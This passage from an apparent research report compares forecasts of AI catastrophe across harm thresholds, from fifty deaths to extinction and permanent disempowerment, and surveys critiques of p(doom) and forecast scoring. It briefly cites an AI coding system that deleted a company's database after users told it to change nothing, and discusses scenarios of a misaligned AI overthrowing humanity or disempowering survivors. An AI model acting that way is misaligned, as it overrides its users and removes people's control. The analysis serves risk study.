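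This view produces a nearly flat stretch on an exceedance curve. Someone who holds it might give 25% to a disaster that kills at least a million people, 22% to one that kills at least 800 million, and 20% to extinction. That leaves 5% for disasters that kill at least a million people but not everyone. Ada and Ben gave the same thresholds 30%, 5% and 1%, which leaves 29% for that range.

The argument is strongest for an all-out contest between humanity and a single AI, but many routes to mass death involve no such contest. Terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen, or AI could help turn a border clash into a nuclear war, and neither would necessarily kill everyone. An AI could also overestimate its strength and attack too soon. Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity,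 and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The last question matters most for disasters of intermediate size, because several years of powerful but beatable systems would leave plenty of time for them to happen.

An AI that could kill the survivors might not do so. Once it had secured permanent control, it might gain almost nothing from hunting people on remote islands, although it could still kill them as a side effect of using up their environment. If it spared them, they would be permanently disempowered. Outcomes would still cluster at two extremes, but the bad extreme would include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so the claim that intermediate outcomes are unlikely rests on this reasoning alone.

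### Smaller harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks the usual debate has focused too much on sudden takeovers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, AI causes one abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects for good. Ord thinks of catastrophe this way, as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

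Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single harm would be existential but each makes the next harder to contain. AI-made propaganda has wrecked public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals break into networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too divided and distrusted to co-ordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

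Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm; these harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of the parts; and the total will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The model assumes that no single person, state or AI dominates the world, so it doesn't require a superintelligent AI to take over. Bales claims only that the outcome is plausible enough to study, and deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, so the model is useful for finding dangers but of little help in estimating their probability.

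These arguments are a good reason not to treat everyday harms and existential risk as separate subjects, but they are weaker evidence that the outcomes form a smooth scale. Kasirzadeh's account relies on tipping points, where a system under steadily growing stress changes all at once, so the damage can increase suddenly even when its causes build up gradually.

The accumulative hypothesis also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors would never rebuild. COVID-19 is also an awkward example because the world economy recovered from it.

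If the hypothesis is right, a curve for the largest single disaster leaves out part of the danger. Years of propaganda and lost jobs would barely change the curve, although they could determine whether society survived the blackout.

### Degrees of lost control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to grade loss of control on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more damage and stopping any process it has already started. If an AI system released a pathogen, for example, engineers might shut the system down within an hour while the epidemic continued for years. The team compares interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, rather than standing the fallen ones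 up again.

They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to stop. Their examples include an AI coding system that wiped a company's database after users had told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can eventually contain it.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

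Deviation ends at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. Stix and colleagues say none of their boundaries is exact and that a scenario can cascade from one degree into another.

The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in extinction. These counts reflect only which scenarios writers chose to describe in detail, so we can't conclude from them that two-thirds of possible losses of control would be bounded. The team also notes that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate, so extinction may be overrepresented among the 12.

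Their chart of the 12 scenarios can't show whether severity and persistence rise together, either. For lack of better data, the team used the same dollar estimate for both, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. A severe disaster that was easy to stop would look as persistent as an equally severe one that nobody could stop. The chart also ends at $550 trillion, or less than $70,000 for each person alive, so it can hardly include the value of future generations. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument would say the chart places extinction far too close to the other disasters.

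The distinction between the two axes is more useful than the chart, but neither axis measures recovery. A war that ended within a year could score low on persistence and still leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. The definition of strict loss of control covers recovery separately, by requiring harm that society can never undo.

### Three endpoints without a common scale

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, question whether the worst outcomes belong on one scale. They describe three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. They characterise a future by whether humans are alive, whether civilisation has enough capacity left, and whether people have meaningful influence over where it is going. Billions of healthy people could have no influence, while a few thousand survivors might govern themselves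 but have no industry, and neither a death toll nor a sum of money would capture both losses.

All three endpoints are permanent, so this view still separates irreversible outcomes from reversible ones, though it rejects a single ranking by size. Extinction is clearly permanent, but permanence is hard to establish for other outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse is not irreversible just because recovery looks unlikely or hasn't happened by a certain date.

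They also argue that the case for extinction must be made separately. People are spread across the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so whatever brings down civilisation needs some further mechanism to kill everyone. This is a strong reply to anyone who infers extinction from a global blackout. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, because the AI they describe could supply that mechanism by pursuing the survivors, and living far apart protects people less from an intelligent enemy than from an accident.

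Someone who gives 2% to extinction, 1% to irreversible collapse and 8% to permanent disempowerment could put the chance of at least one anywhere from 8% to 11%, because these outcomes can overlap. The chance is 11% if no two can happen together, and 8% if extinction and collapse happen only in futures that also count as disempowerment.

Having no common scale is a problem when a policy makes one outcome less likely but another more likely. Suppose a policy would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point but raise that of permanent disempowerment by three. A government can't decide whether to adopt it without judging how bad each outcome is relative to the other. Greaves' measure of lost expected value would allow the comparison, but only for people who agree on what makes a future valuable.

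## How estimates fall as the threshold rises

Raising the threshold of harm can only lower the probability of reaching it or leave that probability unchanged, but the definition doesn't determine how large the drop is. The clearest evidence on its size comes from surveys in which the same people forecast both a fairly small disaster and an enormous one.

### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

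LEAP's forecasters did this in the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel's surveys are monthly, and its experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public for the lower threshold, which is 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying those chances by the experts' 62% gives overall chances of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though only roughly, because medians don't multiply exactly.

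The median expert put the probability of the higher threshold, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The same panel's estimate for the lower threshold by 2050 was 62%, about thirty times as high.

The thirtyfold fall in probability is small next to the rise in deaths, which is 16-millionfold, from 50 to about 800 million. If the fall were even, each tenfold increase in deaths would lower the probability by a little under 40%, so a disaster that reached any given size would have roughly a three-in-five chance of reaching ten times that size. The true slope for deaths must be gentler still, because damage alone can meet the lower threshold, so the experts' chance of fifty deaths may be well under 62%. Two points don't determine the shape of the curve between them, though. The experts may expect a sharp drop after a few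 thousand deaths, then a long flat stretch.

Some forecasters expected the probability to fall because they thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. Others doubted this and gave higher estimates.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* gives estimates for a threshold in between, human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a virology troubleshooting test. At constant rates, the risk over 24 years would be about 7% without those AI advances and 30% with them. Only the difference of 23 percentage points could be due to AI, since people can cause epidemics without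 it. That is still a lot for one type of disaster at 2,000 times LEAP's lower death toll, which suggests that estimates may fall fairly gently at first as the threshold rises.

### How much the pace of progress matters

LEAP also asked for the probability of the larger catastrophe under different assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

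| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the difference arises because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

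The bottom row may now be the most relevant. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026 by more than other forecasters did, and AI experts underestimated it too, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). An expert who gave 2% by 2050 because they expected moderate progress should move towards 5% on seeing rapid progress, even if their view of how dangerous AI is hasn't changed. But even 5% is less than a twelfth of the 62% for the lower threshold, so the choice of threshold affects the 2050 estimate more than the pace of progress does.

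Experts also attribute a larger share of the danger to AI if progress is rapid. In that scenario, they put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, the share was roughly 30%. Some forecasters who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a low share to AI considered the other dangers large enough on their own.

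### Four AI models on the same question

In September 2026 the institute launched AIRO, which puts nearly the same question to the four highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, with at most one per model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model works separately. It chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the main sources. The institute repeats the process every week. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

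On 10 September the four models' median probability that AI would be the proximate cause of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median was 6%, the middle two forecasts add up to 12%, so both must be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, with Opus 5 far below them. The mean of all four is 5.25%.

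By 2050 the models' median was three times that of LEAP's experts, and nearly all of this difference concerns AI. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute gives 8.5% for the models and 4.2% for the experts. Subtracting the AI figures leaves 2.5% and 2.2% for everything else. (Subtracting medians is only approximate, but the two results are close enough to make the point.)

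The models' estimates also imply a distinct period of high risk before 2050, while the experts' estimates spread the risk fairly evenly through the century. The models' cumulative probability rises by about 0.28 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by less than half as much each year after that. The experts' rises by 0.09 points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by 0.06 points a year after that.

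AIRO's four models come from two companies, and because they search the web, they may well have read LEAP's results before making their forecasts. Their forecasts therefore shouldn't be counted as four more independent expert opinions.

AIRO also tests how the forecasts change if AI improves faster than expected. The models' median forecast for the top score on the capabilities index on 10 March 2027, six months ahead, was 176. When each model instead assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. LEAP's scenarios made a much larger difference, but they covered the whole period to 2030, while this test assumes only a slightly better model next March. The factor of 1.42 also deserves less trust than the main forecasts, because AI models did significantly worse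 on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests about a year earlier, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

### How 21.5% can stand beside 0.3%

The Delphi study's results look incompatible with LEAP's. Saeri and colleagues found that experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, cyber-offence and weapons design. This is about seventy times the 0.3% chance that LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030.

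The experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk over the five years to September 2030, they divided 100 points among the scale's five levels of harm. The 21.5% is the average number of points they gave the top level. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The five risks they rated most severe overall were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks (with a 21.0% chance of catastrophe), the centralisation of power (18.0%), competition between developers or states (16.6%) and false information (12.8%).

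The difference in thresholds probably explains only a small part of the gap. A million deaths is about an 800th of LEAP's higher threshold, and Saeri and colleagues give this as a reason why forecasting tournaments produced lower estimates. LEAP's experts gave about 16% by 2031 for the lower threshold and 0.3% by 2030 for the higher one. If that fall were even, lowering the death toll from 800 million to a million would raise the probability only about fivefold, leaving a factor of about fourteen unexplained.

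The "or" clause probably explains much of the rest, since any one of ten kinds of harm was enough to reach the top level. The 12.8% for false information is much more likely to reflect fears of a "global breakdown of truth and trust", which also counted, than of a million deaths. Some experts were also thinking about money. PPC Land quotes one who noted that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would already exceed $1 million. By the same reasoning, two million such losses would reach the catastrophic level.

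The figures also come from a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody takes further measures against AI risks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, though all 24 risks stayed at 5% or above. LEAP's experts could allow for whatever precautions they expected when they gave their 0.3%.

The type of average also matters, because LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means. If seven experts out of ten give a catastrophe a 1% chance and the other three give it 70%, the median is 1% but the mean is 21.7%. The estimates for dangerous capabilities may have been skewed in a similar way. The 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 experts who claimed to know about this risk rated it, this interval implies a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of roughly 27 percentage points. Nobody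 can answer below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that many experts gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones. The median was probably well below the mean of 21.5%.

The two studies also asked different people. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, while LEAP's panel has a wider mix of technologists and economists. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually worried about them, and that experts may be especially concerned about the areas they know best. Only 163 of the 826 people invited, either directly or on colleagues' recommendations, completed the survey.

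The gap is harder to explain because LEAP asked about AI catastrophes of every kind together, while the 21.5% covers only one of the 24 risks. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 24 must be at least as high. For the five risks rated most severe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63% if the risks were independent and 21.5% if they overlapped completely. They do overlap to some extent, because an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring one from the separate figures.

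There may also be some real disagreement between the two groups of experts. Any single disaster that killed a million people or caused $100 billion in damage would meet LEAP's lower threshold. Yet the LEAP experts put the chance of crossing that threshold by 2031, from any kind of AI risk, at only about 16%. So the Delphi experts' 21.5% for a single risk must also reflect intangible harms, losses that build up over many incidents, a few very high answers that raise the mean, or a more pessimistic view of AI. Most likely it reflects all of these, and neither study can separate them.

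### From a tenth of humanity to extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had separate questions on catastrophe and extinction. It ran from June to October, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote detailed rationales, with prizes for the persuasive ones.

Hadshar gives median forecasts for AI-caused catastrophe and AI-caused extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Raising the threshold to extinction lowered the experts' figure by a factor of four and the superforecasters' by a factor of between five and six. The choice of group changed these 2100 forecasts by at least as much as the choice between these two thresholds.

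The drop from catastrophe to extinction was much steeper for earlier dates. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35% and of extinction at 0.02%, a more than seventeenfold drop. The superforecasters put the chances at 0.01% and 0.0001%, a hundredfold drop. The forecasters presumably thought that killing everyone would take far more capable AI than killing a tenth of humanity, and that such AI was unlikely to exist by 2030.

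After the tournament, some participants estimated the risk of extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. This raised the superforecasters' median for 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the main results because fewer people answered.) The experts' median was then six times the superforecasters', instead of nearly nine times. As in LEAP, part of the disagreement about danger was about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

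The median expert across all fields put the probability of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, which superforecasters considered nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Few people changed their minds during months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading one another. The institute later tried again with 22 people in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

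The experts' figure for an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% in these forecasts, made in 2022, to 5% in LEAP's in 2026. A change in who answered probably explains this better than a drop in worry, which would be surprising after four years of very fast progress. Only about 30 AI experts gave the 2022 figure, and they had volunteered to spend months thinking about threats to humanity. About 42% of the tournament's experts across all fields had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AIRO's figures of 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 are close to the 5% and 12% that the 2022 experts gave. Its models may have produced similar figures independently, or they may have retrieved the old forecasts online.

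### When disempowerment counts too

People who work on preventing these disasters give much higher numbers, but usually for a broader outcome. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 attendees who allowed the organisers to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

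That 25% includes outcomes without extinction or mass death. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans like those alive today no longer existed. The respondents therefore did not all interpret the question the same way, and we can't tell how much of the median belongs to each outcome.

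The question also didn't name AI as the cause, although AI was the main subject of the meeting. People rarely become leaders in this field unless they already think the risk is high, so the survey is good evidence of their views but poor evidence of the views of AI experts in general.

Their disagreement had little to do with when they expected AGI. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timing would account for about 6% of the variation in risk. LEAP's experts, in contrast, gave risks five times as high for 2050 when they assumed rapid progress instead of slow. The two results are compatible because a faster pace can raise nearly everyone's estimate while people still disagree widely about how dangerous AI would be at any given pace.

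### Which figures can be compared

The table below lists the main forecasts in order of threshold, with permanent disempowerment last because it doesn't fit on a scale of deaths. All figures are medians except the Delphi study's, which is a mean. A dash means there is no figure for that date.

| Threshold | Group and year of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion, in one AI-driven event | LEAP public, 2026 | – | 35% | – |
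| Same | LEAP experts, 2026 | – | 62% | – |
| Same | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | – | 70% | – |
| 1 million deaths, $100 billion or intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | Delphi experts, 2025 | 21.5% | – | – |
| Death of a tenth of humanity, caused by AI | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Same | AIRO's four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Same | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
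| Same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, caused by AI | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | AI safety leaders, 2026 | – | – | 25% |

Readers can see the effect of the threshold by comparing rows for the same group and date, either LEAP's experts on their two thresholds by 2050 or one tournament group on catastrophe and extinction. They can see how groups differ by comparing the three LEAP rows at the top, the two tournament groups, or the four rows on the death of a tenth of humanity. Those four use nearly the same wording, but they mix forecasts from 2022 and 2026, so a difference between them may come from the date as well as the group. The Delphi row and the safety leaders' row have no close match in the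 table.

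## Whether these probabilities mean anything

Some critics think figures like these only measure how worried people are. Several of them wrote in September and October 2026, after Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. They mostly object to probabilities of human extinction, which nobody has ever observed, and object much less to forecasts of smaller disasters.

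### Probabilities without a record

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than a century of aviation data, but extinction by AI has no such baseline. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) makes the same contrast with COVID-19, for which epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks.

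Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest version of this objection earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. For asteroids, astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and can use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would ruin the world's harvests. For superintelligent AI there are no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares such experts to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of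 heart failure at anything from 0.1% to 99%.

The spread of estimates is a good reason to distrust any single one, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A patient whose cardiologists disagreed that widely about his risk of a heart attack wouldn't be reassured. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask whether anyone would believe them if they announced, without evidence, an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would, because an alien landing seems very improbable to begin with. The dispute is about whether human extinction from AI should start from a similarly low probability. People who think companies are close to building machines that can outwit humanity will say it should start higher.

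A government also cannot avoid judging the risk by refusing to name a probability. If it decides against requiring safety tests because they cost too much, it is treating the risk as too small to justify the cost, even if no official writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject. The same objection would apply to a restriction based on a warning without numbers, and citizens would find that warning harder to challenge than a numerical estimate.

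### Borrowed authority

Gold also complains that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate. Hubinger left college in 2019, and Coxon had spent three years training models. Gold thinks neither has the broad experience of biology, infrastructure and government that the question requires. Cantrill agrees in *The contagion of fear* (2026), and adds that fear spreads through a profession until the number of frightened experts looks like evidence. Cantrill, a computer engineer, recalls a student prank in which he and some friends told a crowded computer lab that a virus was spreading. People panicked and lost their work, and some still believed in the virus after the pranksters confessed.

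The pranksters knew there was no virus, while Hubinger and Coxon seem to believe what they say. Still, Cantrill is right about double counting. If fifty researchers say 10% mainly because they heard it from one another, they provide little more evidence than one would.

Their lack of credentials is a weaker objection, because no profession covers the whole question. Alignment researchers know more than most people about whether developers can control their models, but less about whether a hostile AI could kill everyone. Virologists and hardware engineers have the opposite problem. Cantrill's best argument is that AI can act on the physical world only through machines that people build and control, and that robots can't yet replace those people. This argument doesn't depend on credentials, and anyone who finds it convincing should lower their estimate.

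Cantrill wants extraordinary evidence for such an extraordinary claim, and Gold would like experts to give their warnings without numbers. But Gold concedes that credences help people compare and revise their beliefs. Even without a number, the warning from Anthropic's head of alignment science would carry the authority of his position, but the public would not know how likely he thought the disaster was.

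### Exchanging numbers

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found a way to hold experts to account by defining an event with an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford writes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" if the event is the death of everyone. Even an accurate forecast can overlook an important question. The planners at one maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Harford wonders whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI.

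People who are very worried about AI sometimes doubt these probabilities too. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that p(doom) has become "some sort of weird astrological sign" and that most people have never had the training to give a meaningful number. Longer discussion doesn't necessarily help. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the 2022 tournament changed few minds.

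People who defend these probabilities usually reply that words are worse. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story to show how differently people interpret the same number, since they would reserve the label for a figure about a thousand times lower. But without the number, other optimists would have assumed that Khan agreed with them, and nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

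A rough number is enough for this purpose. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people who work at AI companies for theirs. If the answer is below 1%, the conversation should be about whether the danger is real, and if it is 80%, about what someone in that job ought to do. The host of one online debate show, who asks guests for their p(doom), concedes that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone were between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of the guests don't accept that range, and some give figures like 0.1%. A 10% risk is a hundred times as large as a 0.1% risk, and people who hold these two estimates will usually want different policies.

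### What forecasters can score

Harford also grants that smaller losses of money or life can be observed and "might well tell us something about larger risks". This is the main advantage of a graded scale. By 2031 we will know whether any AI-driven event has killed fifty people or done $100 billion of damage, which LEAP's experts gave roughly a 16% chance. On the prediction market Manifold, traders can bet on how large an AI disaster will happen before 2029 through a series of questions, although most of these had fewer than 15 traders when *Probability of AI-caused disaster* described them.

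A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who gives every day the yearly average chance of rain will be well calibrated and no help to anyone planning a picnic. Scoring rules therefore also reward forecasts that come close to what happened. The most common is the Brier score:

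Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 16% chance scores 0.16², or about 0.03, if it doesn't happen and 0.84², or about 0.71, if it does.

Rare events are hard to score this way. Suppose each event in a long series has a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who always says 1% will average 0.0099, while forecasters who always say 0% or 2% will both average 0.0100. One of those two thinks the events are impossible and the other thinks they are twice as likely as they are, yet they get the same score, which is barely worse than a perfect forecaster's.

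The logarithmic score, another common rule, gives the second forecaster an unlimited penalty if any of the events happens, but its penalties for exaggeration are almost as small as the Brier score's. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster scores better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

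Those totals assume that the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so only one event in a hundred is rare enough to tell the two forecasters apart. A test using only rare events would be much quicker. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happened, we could suspect exaggeration, because that result would have only a 5% chance if the forecasts were right. But nobody can find 300 independent AI disasters to ask about, because the same advances in AI affect all of them, and a single disaster with 100,000 deaths would settle the questions about every lower death toll.

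Another approach is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, so they can be scored without waiting for the event. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used it for their long-range questions. In earlier tests, including some on the effects of COVID-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. It probably works less well where evidence is scarce because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is then to copy the last published median.

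### Whether skill carries over

Forecasters' scores on less severe harms help us judge their extinction forecasts only if people who do well on ordinary questions also judge extinction well. The best test so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scored the 38 of the same tournament's 172 questions that already had answers. The most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long-term risks. If they had, that would have been some reason to adopt it. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero.

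Given this result, we can't yet use short-range scores to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe, but it doesn't show that those forecasts are worthless. The test was also fairly weak. None of the 38 questions was about a disaster caused by AI, and superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, which left little difference in skill to compare with their views on risk. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether short-range skill extends to long-range questions.

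The tournament provides some evidence against Shendruk's claim that averaging hunches just turns many baseless numbers into one. On the resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everyone shares, and the forecasters shared a tendency to underestimate AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts.

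AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on a test called ForecastBench. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives the scores on a scale where perfect foresight would earn 100 and answering 50% to everything would earn 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

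The superforecasters' score dates from 2024, when they answered a different set of questions, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to make the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with forecasts people made two years ago. The firm has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute itself says that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found a different problem. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. As of August, none of the 527 forecasters it had tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price, and most had done worse than if they had copied it.

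Even undisputed parity between AI and human forecasters would be little evidence that either can predict AI disasters. New systems join the main ranking 50 days after they submit forecasts, so their first scores come from questions that resolve within weeks, on subjects such as share prices and elections. There is already one sign that the skill doesn't carry over to forecasting AI itself. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one in September.

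Todd found the same bias on most of the questions he reviewed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. More than a thousand AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. They underestimated AI's capabilities, but Todd's review gives no sign that they underestimated its effects on the world, and a disaster would be one of those effects.

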